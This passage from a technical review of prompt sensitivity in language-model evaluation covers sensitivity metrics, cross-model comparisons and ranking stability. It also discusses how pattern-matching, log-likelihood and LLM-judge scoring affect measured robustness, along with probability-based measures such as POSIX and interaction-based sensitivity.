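The model answers only questions 1 and 2 correctly with template 1, and only questions 3 and 4 with template 2. Accuracy is 50 percent with both templates, so its spread and standard deviation are zero, although every answer changes. Answer consistency is 0, and PromptSensiScore and Errica and colleagues' sensitivity are both 1, the worst possible values. Errica and colleagues' consistency is also 1, but that is its best possible value, because every question gets one "yes" and one "no".

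Errica and colleagues tested four models on five datasets with 30 rephrasings of each task description. After excluding cases with sensitivity below 0.05, they found almost no correlation (−0.03) between sensitivity and consistency.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measured how much an accuracy spread leaves out. It compares the spread between template averages with the average spread on individual questions:

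interaction fraction = 1 − (spread of the averages) / (average spread per question)

The fraction is 0 if the same templates are best and worst for every question, and 1 in the four-question example. It averaged 0.54 across 11 datasets and four models. It was highest on tasks such as WiC, which tests word meanings, and lowest on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly on almost every question. A study that reported only the best and worst template would therefore have missed about half of the variation that Sadrieh measured. The share depends on the number of templates, because one odd reply among 15 is enough to give a question a wide spread.

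Romanou and colleagues instead divide the total variance of the scores into two parts. If a model gets question *i* right in a share *q_i* of versions, then

Var(s) = Var(q_i) + mean of q_i(1 − q_i)

The variance of *q_i* reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the rest of the total variance comes from changes within a question. They use the term "brittleness" for the within-question share of the total. It was about half for most of their open models and more than 25 percent for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this share also includes the noise floor, and they describe the within-question variance as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

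### From formatting tests to frontier models

Sadrieh's review of earlier work describes two studies from 2024. Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and separators, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions and evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using 6.5 million instances. They found that paraphrases changed the ranking of models as well as their scores.

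The 76-point figure is a maximum over many formats, so it can reflect one peculiar case. In the collection by Habba and colleagues, the accuracy of the open model OLMo on HellaSwag varied even more, from 1 to 99 percent. One of their option orders puts the correct answer first. A model that always chose the first option would score 100 percent with that order and close to zero whenever the correct answer was elsewhere. That may explain the range, though it would still be a serious fault in the model. Averaging over all the other prompt choices gives more moderate effects, such as an 8 percent difference in Mistral's accuracy between instruction wordings.

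In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) extended the method to models that also take images or video. They tried 61 prompts on ten models and found accuracy differences of up to 15 percent. When they ran the open models three times on one benchmark, the standard deviation was less than 0.3 points, so rerun noise explains little of these differences.

Romanou and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison that includes recent commercial models, though its two commercial models both date from 2025 and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the most harmful rewrite of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

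| Model | Word-level changes, such as typos | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

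Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Padding, which adds only a few meaningless characters at either end of the prompt, hardly affected GPT-5 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may make the models look more robust than they are, because a paraphrase by GPT-4o could put a question into more standard language and make it easier.

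Alkaeed compared general models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, with medical ones such as BioLlama3 and ClinicalBERT on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Both groups usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one question about a longtime smoker with a productive cough, a model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease under the original wording but switched to pulmonary edema when the sentence was restructured. Specialised training evidently does not guarantee stability. The study is weaker evidence on whether such training improves or reduces stability, because ClinicalBERT and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than medical training.

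### What a broad comparison reveals

Studies that test many models on many tasks can show where instability concentrates. Romanou and colleagues found that differences between rewordings of the same question made up more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty dominated on four other benchmarks. They attribute the high shares to saturation, where models know most of the answers and their remaining errors come largely from the wording. On GPQA, the high share could also come from weak models that are close to guessing and so change their answers easily.

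Measuring sensitivity for each question can locate a problem more precisely. In one task, Errica and colleagues had models sort questions by the type of answer they call for. The questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive to rephrasing were nearly all about dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The dataset classes these as "Number", but the prompt did not include this rule, and the omission caused much of the apparent instability. For the ten most sensitive questions, Llama 3 chose the correct class in 51 percent of the rephrased prompts. Adding a sentence to explain that dates count as numbers raised this to 86 percent.

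Large collections also show which remedies work in general. Habba and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt consistently reduced sensitivity, although the accuracy range still exceeded 20 percent on all the datasets they plotted. However, Romanou and colleagues found that padding was particularly harmful in prompts with worked examples, lowering performance by as much as 27 percent.

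Differences between models are harder to generalise. In the *DOVE* collection, Greek letters as option labels gave one model its best accuracy but were only third best for Mistral. On CommitmentBank, a three-class language task, Errica and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.203 for Mixtral and 0.018 for Llama 3 with a plain task description. When they also described each class, the values were 0.013 and 0.016. Mixtral was about eleven times as sensitive as Llama 3 with the plain description, but the two models were almost equal with the fuller one. Sensitivity therefore depends on the task and the style of prompt as well as the model.

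### Whether rankings survive

If every model lost the same number of points after a rewrite, their order would not change. The usual check is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models, where *d* is the number of places that a model moves and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open models on each task before and after rewriting the prompts, and the order changed in 63 percent of cases. This figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves the rank correlation ρ at 0.94 and could happen on a rerun if their scores were almost equal. The correlations are more informative. In prompts without worked examples, ρ averaged 0.87 to 0.91 when the rewrite split words or added spaces around punctuation, which is a mild reshuffle. It averaged 0.63 to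 0.67 when the rewrite added quotation marks or line breaks as padding, about as much disruption as one model falling three places while three others each move up one.

Rewording the instructions to a model that grades others can also change how it ranks them. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under five paraphrases of a judging prompt. On one task, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On other tasks the order was partly stable, but the top-ranked model still changed.

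*AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. Its results are more reassuring, since the rankings under five rewordings agreed more than chance would predict in most comparisons. But agreement above chance is only weak evidence of stability, and the scores changed considerably. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one of the rewordings. Some of this change may be a reasonable response to differences in meaning, because one rewording states that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

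A leaderboard based on a single prompt can also favour a particular model. Habba and colleagues compared each model's accuracy under a benchmark's original prompt with its average over all prompts. Mistral's accuracy under the original was more than one standard deviation above its average on 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. If the original prompt were typical and accuracy across prompts followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this would happen on about nine subjects. Ranking models by their average over many prompts would have placed Mistral lower relative to any model without this advantage.

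### Why a correlation is not a cause

A comparison across models can show that stable models tend to have some feature, such as large size, but not that the feature makes them stable. Larger models usually also have different training data, more recent training methods and higher accuracy, and any of these confounders could explain their stability.

In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave nine models paraphrased requests, converted the free-text replies into vectors, and measured the average distance between replies to equivalent requests. GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo averaged about 0.64, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B averaged about 0.42. Li and colleagues describe a boundary between older models and those tuned to follow instructions, but the groups differ in age, size and tuning, so any of these could account for the gap. The grouping also doesn't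 fit all the results, because MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter model from the supposedly most stable group, had a higher average than Mistral-7B from the middle one.

Accuracy is a particularly troublesome confounder because it limits how much instability a model can show. Suppose a model's average accuracy over two versions of a test is *Ā*. The share of questions on which it switches between right and wrong can be at most

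2 × min(Ā, 1 − Ā)

At 95 percent accuracy this is 10 percent of questions, and at 60 percent accuracy it is 80 percent. A more accurate model therefore tends to have a lower PromptSensiScore, even if its training did not specifically target stability.

Differences in how well models follow instructions can have the opposite effect. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that the two commercial models in their study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than the open ones. Their 61 prompts include one that asks the model to act as a careless student and another that gives a 25 percent chance that option A is correct. A model that follows such instructions well should change its answers, which is how Ismithdeen and colleagues interpret the result. The test conditions also differed. On the video benchmark, the open models were tested on all 4,000 items but the commercial models on only 100,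 so a single changed answer moved a commercial model's accuracy by 1 point and an open model's by 0.025 points. This alone would make the commercial models' scores vary more from prompt to prompt.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Alkaeed cites *ProSA* as finding that larger models are comparatively robust, while *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites it as finding that they are not uniformly robust. Both could be true if the trend has exceptions. Sadrieh mentions an exception from Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation across prompts was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

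### Matched comparisons

Comparing models that share most of their history reduces confounding. Models of different sizes within a family often have similar training, and in Romanou and colleagues' results, the larger ones were not always more stable. Padding lowered accuracy twice as much for Llama 3.1 8B as for the 70B version, but more than twice as much for the 8B Qwen model as for the 4B. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size but were trained differently. The later version lost less accuracy to padding and added context but slightly more to word-level changes, so the changes in training did not improve stability in every case.

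A base model has learned only to continue text, and further training on instructions and answers produces its instruction-tuned version. The two share an architecture and initial training, so a difference between them points to the tuning. Sadrieh cites earlier work in which instruction tuning raised average performance but left prompt sensitivity largely unchanged. Comparing the two models does not show which part of the tuning caused a difference. The prompts can also favour one model, because tuning usually uses a chat format that the base model has never learned.

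The most closely matched comparison is between two settings of the same model. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on word-level rewrites with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. But in this test most of the sensitivity to the rewrites remained, with the loss they caused shrinking only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

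In a thesis, Sadrieh also varied the training, using different methods to train copies of four base models on the same underlying examples, then tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks did not appear in training. Simply training on several wordings of each task improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation within questions.

One possible reason is that the wordings interfere with each other. During training, each wording produces its own adjustment to the model's weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57 percent of the weights, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh tested two methods that pick the stronger direction for each weight and average only the adjustments in that direction. They nearly halved the variance within questions for the two smallest models, with little loss of accuracy.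 For those models, the new methods used the same learning rate as ordinary training on several wordings, so this is good evidence that how the adjustments are combined affects stability.

Sadrieh claims this advantage only for the small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The experiments cannot show whether size is the reason, because the training technique also differed. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the small models but trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

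## Whether a change in text belongs to the model or to the test

A score can change after a prompt is rewritten because the model changed its answer, but also because the scoring program misread a reply or the rewrite asked for something different. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the last two causes.

### How a reply becomes a score

A program can search a reply for a pattern such as "The answer is B". In log-likelihood scoring, the program instead ignores the reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. A second language model, called a judge, can also read the reply and decide whether it is correct.

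Pattern matching fails when a model phrases its answer unexpectedly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a pattern matcher failed on 97.6 percent of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM but on almost none from the 9-billion version. For a small Llama 3 model, the failure rate was 5.2 percent on the easier ARC questions and 47.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of these replies may contain no answer. But if rewording a prompt changes how often the matcher fails, measured accuracy will change even when the model picks the same options.

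Extraction errors can also reverse a ranking. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen3 32B on MMLU under pattern matching but lost to it when either a judge or humans graded the replies. The pattern matcher had trouble with formatting such as bold or boxed text.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends log-likelihood scoring because it requires no extraction or sampling. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) objects that this method does not evaluate the text a model produces. A model might assign the highest likelihood to B before it starts writing, then work through the problem and answer C.

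### The case that sensitivity is an artifact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring answers by pattern matching or log-likelihood. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each benchmark, they used 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, option labels or requested answer format. All models used greedy decoding.

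Hua and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual scoring method with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. The usual method was log-likelihood scoring for three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it was word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. They scored SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, only with the judge.

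The largest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

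Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
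| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rankings on GPQA Diamond remained quite unstable even with the judge. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the judge's ranking included all seven models, but probably partly because the commercial models were stronger, which made some of the order easy to reproduce. On MATH, the careful rule-based program was as consistent as the judge, so fixed rules are not a problem in themselves.

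The improvement does not seem to depend on recent progress in models. For Llama 2 7B, an older model, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, the two methods score different outputs. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge reads the generated text. The results show that written answers were steadier than option probabilities, but not that log-likelihood scoring misread the answers. Some of the probability shifts may be real changes in the model that don't change the text, as in the torque problem. Others may come from a mismatch between the template and the scoring. One template requires a reply that starts with "I have chosen option", so a scorer that checks for a letter immediately after the prompt would check the wrong place. Either way, the results are evidence against the claim in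 *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* that log-likelihood scoring reduces the influence of phrasing.

The human check is the strongest part of the study. Three students graded replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. The judge's verdicts closely matched the students' majority verdicts, for an overall kappa of 0.92. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students also agreed less with each other there.

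The students' grades also show that some sensitivity remains. Replies were all correct or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 73 percent of questions, and for 52 percent on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues consider this minimal variation. The criterion is demanding, because a single differing reply is enough to fail it. On ARC-Challenge, 14 percent of questions failed, but if Gemma 2's accuracy on the sample matched its overall accuracy, the reported agreement implies that two randomly chosen templates would produce different grades on only about 4 percent. Gemma 2's average accuracy hardly changed across templates on this benchmark, so the changes on individual questions must have largely cancelled out.

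The study found that, on short questions with a reference answer, the correctness of written replies varied less across these templates than the older scoring suggested. It did not test essays or advice, which have no single reference answer, or rewrites that introduce typos.

### Judges are sensitive too

Replacing a scoring program with a judge adds another language model, and Subasic and colleagues found that judges' verdicts can depend on wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this more broadly, with 25 judges and 880 items from four tasks. Each judge received an item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, which might ask whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct".

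Where the noise floor was low enough to draw a conclusion, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points beyond that floor when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded this threshold. The coherence loss shrank to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low, so much of it comes from the five-point scale.

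A low noise floor again did not guarantee stability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave identical coherence ratings when the instruction stayed the same, but rewording the instruction changed a third of the ratings.

These results do not refute Hua and colleagues, because none of the four tasks has a reference answer. Deciding whether a reply matches a reference is usually easier than rating coherence. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. If both judges read the same replies, most of the variation under Gemini's judging came from the judging itself.

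Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of responses on 29 tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The test was difficult because the paired responses were nearly equal in quality.

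Yagubyan also tried a second judging prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts for eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because agreement on eight of ten questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. Majorities on close questions can also change by chance, even with 20 runs.

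### How a judge distorts the measurement

A lenient judge can hide a real difference between prompts. Suppose that a judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, then

measured accuracy = t·a + f·(1 − a)

The measured difference in accuracy between two prompts is therefore the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*. Suppose rewording lowers true accuracy from 80 to 60 percent. If the judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, measured accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, only half of the true loss. This effect is unlikely to explain much of the stability that Hua and colleagues found, because their judge agreed closely with humans.

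A judge can also create a difference in measured accuracy if its errors depend on how a reply is written. Suppose the two prompts produce replies in different formats, true accuracy is 80 percent under both, and the judge rejects all wrong answers. If the judge accepts every right answer in one format but only 90 percent of them in the other, measured accuracy will be 80 percent for the first and 72 percent for the second.

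Random errors mostly affect comparisons of individual questions. If each verdict has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, two equally correct replies will receive different verdicts 9.5 percent of the time. PromptSensiScore would count all of these differences as prompt sensitivity.

For judges that give graded scores, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of what it grades. They use a model from educational testing, in which the probability that an item receives a score of at least *k* under version *p* of the judging prompt is

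P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ − β_pk)))

Here *θ* is the item's quality, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The threshold *β_pk* is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring at least *k*, and *α_p* measures how sharply the judge distinguishes better items from worse ones. A rewording that lowers all the thresholds makes the judge more lenient, while one that lowers *α_p* makes it less able to tell items of different quality apart.

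But *θ* is estimated from the judge's own scores, so a bias that appears under every version can be mistaken for quality. Choi and colleagues therefore also compare the estimates with human ratings. They apply the method only to small changes (typos, line breaks and synonyms) and treat a restructured judging prompt as a new instrument that needs its own validation.

### Rewrites that change the task

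A comparison between two prompts that ask for different things is invalid, even if the scoring is perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its factuality templates reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that assessed a statement consistently had to give opposite answers under the two templates, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

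Human reviewers can check whether two prompts mean the same thing. Subasic and colleagues' human annotators agreed closely across rewordings, which is indirect evidence that the rewordings preserved meaning. Review is most practical when researchers reword the instruction and leave the item alone. The 880 items in the rebuilt benchmark use only 40 pairs of instructions, so a reviewer could check them in an afternoon, though no independent reviewer had done so for its release. If researchers reword the questions, each one needs a separate check. Reviewers can also disagree, and two prompts with the same meaning may not be equally hard to read. The instructions within a pair differ in reading difficulty by up to 3.7 school grades.

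AI screening is cheaper, but the screening model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the rewrites. Hu and colleagues used the same model to write and review a later set of 702 approved rewrites. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that a model-based check approved all of their instruction pairs, but they disregard the result because the checkers consulted the software that had generated the pairs.

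Screening can also be too strict. Hu and colleagues' AI-assisted audit of 600 rewritten MMLU questions rejected all 300 that had a compound or cleft structure (a cleft sentence is "It was Anna who called" instead of "Anna called") and 39 of the other 300. On questions that Qwen3-32B had originally answered correctly, the rejected rewrites caused errors 7.4 percent of the time and the approved ones 8.6 percent. If the rejected rewrites had seriously changed the questions, they should have caused more errors. The audit's records also show that some decisions were made by default, with exceptions listed, so it's unclear whether every rewrite was reviewed individually.

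A formal proof, like the one behind Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, gives the strongest guarantee that the correct answer has not changed. But it works only for tasks with a formal solution, and it does not show how a reader would interpret the wording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use a weaker automatic check, which confirms that both instructions allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. The check would catch the fault in their earlier version, but it cannot show that a model treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as equivalent.

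### White-box studies inherit the problem

White-box methods still need equivalent prompts, because a hidden state should change when the meaning changes. When Alkaeed's software replaced "auscultation" with "stethoscope", a model that understood both words would have represented them differently. A large distance between the hidden states would then be a sign of comprehension rather than instability.

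Hu and colleagues predict which rewrites will turn a right answer into a wrong one, using the model's original margin and the movement of its hidden states. Their predictor's AUROC was 0.953 on the rewrites that passed the audit and 0.961 on those that failed it, so the result does not depend on including the rejected rewrites. But because the predictor worked about as well on rewrites that may have changed the question, its success cannot establish that the changes it predicts are faults.

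Interventions also can't show whether a model should have kept its original answer after a prompt was rewritten, because that depends on what the rewritten prompt meant. If restoring a hidden state from the original prompt brings back the original answer, this shows only that the state influences the answer.

The scoring problem can also carry over. Hu and colleagues treat the letter from A to D with the highest logit immediately after the prompt as the model's answer. This is a form of log-likelihood scoring, and some of the errors it records might not appear in a written reply.

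### Checks that separate the explanations

Researchers can save the replies and score them in several ways. If a difference between prompts appears under pattern matching but disappears when humans or a validated judge grade the same text, the scoring caused it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used this approach after finding that models ranked differently in Korean and English. Better extraction of the Korean answers brought the failure rate below 15 percent for every model, and the paper concludes that extraction errors were unlikely to be the main cause of the ranking differences.

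How unreadable replies are scored can determine whether accuracy appears to rise or fall. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong under the original prompt. Under a rewritten prompt, it gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and the other 20 replies are unreadable. Counting those 20 as wrong gives a fall from 60 to 50 percent, while excluding them gives a rise to 62.5 percent. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts them as wrong because following the requested format is part of the task. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) never counts an unreadable multiple-choice reply as wrong, but records which method produced each verdict. Counting them as wrong makes sense if another program has to read the answer, but much less sense if the aim is to measure knowledge. *QVAC Genesis III* keeps the difference visible by recording "no answer" and "multiple answers" as separate outcomes.

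Evaluators need to measure the judge's noise floor separately and test the judge with reworded instructions. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-run verdict, and that even 50 runs were not enough on the hardest questions. Majority voting reduces random errors but cannot remove a consistent bias towards a particular format.

A test can rule out a changed task by using edits that provably keep the correct answer the same. Reordering the options of an ordinary multiple-choice question is such an edit, as long as no option refers to the position of another. Reordering can also help show whether another kind of rewrite changed the question. Hu and colleagues tested rewritten questions in four option orders, using only questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly in every order before the rewrite. Of the 32 rewrites that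 caused an error, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. If a rewrite had changed which answer was correct, a model that understood it should have chosen the new answer in every order. Most of these errors are therefore better explained by instability in the model's choice of option than by a changed question.

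## Studies that use token probabilities

A model can become much less confident in an answer without changing it. Suppose it answers "B" with a probability of 0.90 under one wording of a question and 0.60 under another. With greedy decoding it replies "B" both times, and repeated runs would not reveal the difference. A grey-box method can detect this loss of confidence before the answer changes.

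### Log-probability differences

The usual measure is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, in units called nats. In this example it is ln 0.90 − ln 0.60 = 0.41 nats. A difference of 1 nat means one probability is about 2.7 times the other. Mishra and colleagues measured a fall of 10.03 nats in the torque problem, which means the right answer became about 23,000 times less likely.

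Most answers are longer than one token, and the model may not produce the answer that interests the researcher. Teacher forcing solves both problems. The researcher appends a chosen answer *y* to the prompt *x* and reads the probability of each token in *y*, given the prompt and the tokens of *y* before it. The logarithms then add up:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's total log-probability is ln 0.72 = −0.33. If rewriting the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.5, the total falls by 0.47 nats to ln 0.45 = −0.80.

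Teacher forcing measures the probability of one string, but a model can express the same answer in several ways. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) therefore scores several paraphrases of each option in a multiple-choice test and keeps the best score. In one example, two almost identical phrases scored −8.2 and −8.1. One was only about 1.1 times as likely as the other, but this difference flipped the model's choice. Longer strings also tend to score lower because every extra token adds another negative term. This is a problem when comparing different answers, but not when comparing the same answer under two prompts.

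As a secondary check, Mishra and colleagues describe comparing the probabilities of all possible answers under two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This captures shifts in probability from one wrong answer to another, which the log-probability of the right answer can miss. But it requires a list of possible answers or repeated sampling, so their main measure is the log-probability of the right answer.

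A detectable shift can also be too small to matter. *Compared to What?* reports both divergences and the share of answers that flip. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a targeted edit flipped no more answers than a baseline edit, and its divergence was only 0.012 higher.

### Noise and access

Token probabilities vary between identical runs, so studies that use them also need a noise floor. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same prompts, in batches with other randomly chosen prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, and the difference comes from the softmax function. With two candidate tokens, a small shift *δ* in one logit changes that token's probability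 *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A shift of 0.05 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.0125 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.0005.

The same shift changes a token's log-probability, ln *p*, by about (1 − *p*)*δ*, which is close to zero for a very likely token but almost the full 0.05 for a very unlikely one. Log-probabilities are therefore noisiest when a study tracks an improbable right answer. Rounding errors are still far too small to explain the torque result, since they typically moved logits by only a few hundredths in Du and colleagues' tests of TinyLlama.

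Even noisy probabilities can be much more informative than text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish five open models from 290 altered copies, some of which had received only a single step of extra training. They sent the one-letter prompt "x", requested one token with its log-probabilities, and averaged the values over ten requests. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, which used 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The experiment changed the model instead of the prompt, but log-probabilities should be similarly efficient at detecting the effect of rewriting a prompt.

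Many services don't provide token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, and found that 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each step. That is often enough to compare the leading options in a multiple-choice question, but not to score an improbable answer.

### POSIX

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, turn log-probability differences into a prompt sensitivity index that doesn't require a correct answer. The model first responds to each of *N* versions of a prompt. Teacher forcing then gives the probability of every response under every version. If *y_j* is the response to version *x_j* and contains *L_j* tokens, the sensitivity for that prompt is

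ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σ_i Σ_j (1 / L_j) |log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j)|

POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompts in a dataset. Dividing by *L_j* makes long and short responses comparable. The index is zero if each response has the same probability under every version of the prompt, but it can be positive even when all the responses are identical.

Two made-up cases with one-token answers show how it works.

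| Probabilities under version 1 | Probabilities under version 2 | Greedy answer | ψ in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.99 | A: 0.55 | A both times | ln(0.99 / 0.55) = 0.59 |
| A: 0.60, B: 0.30 | A: 0.40, B: 0.50 | Changes from A to B | [ln(0.60 / 0.40) + ln(0.50 / 0.30)] / 2 = 0.46 |

The index is higher in the case where the answer stays the same. This fits the aim of Chatterjee and colleagues, who count a change in confidence as sensitivity. But it means a model with a higher POSIX will not necessarily change its answers more often.

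They applied the index to eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 rewrites of each type. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 for changes of template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. A value of 1.12 means the probability of a response typically changed by a factor of about three per token. Some of this change may have little to do with which option the model chose, because the responses were five tokens long and naming an option takes only one.

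On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the largest effect for six of the eight models. Here the index can be high even when two responses mean the same thing, because a model may assign a low probability to its own earlier wording.

Adding one worked example to the prompt usually reduced POSIX, though by very different amounts. For template changes on MMLU, POSIX fell from 1.22 to 0.20 in Mistral 7B but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in the instruction-tuned version. Neither instruction tuning nor using a larger model reliably reduced it.

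### Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity

POSIX measures how much a response's probability changes, but does not identify which words in the question are involved. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) investigates this by hiding words. Its measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), is based on interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, although neither word does alone.

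The method treats the words of the question and its answer options as variables and the template around them as a fixed background. It replaces every possible combination of the words with a mask token, so a question with *n* words has 2^n versions. For each version *x* it records a score, the log odds of the correct answer:

v(x) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where *p* is the probability of the correct token. The interaction of a set of words *S* is then

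I_S = Σ_{S′ ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(x_S′)

where |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *x_S′* is the input with only the words in *S′* visible. The alternating signs remove everything that smaller sets of words already explain. For two words, the formula takes the score with both visible, subtracts the score for each word alone, and adds back the score with neither.

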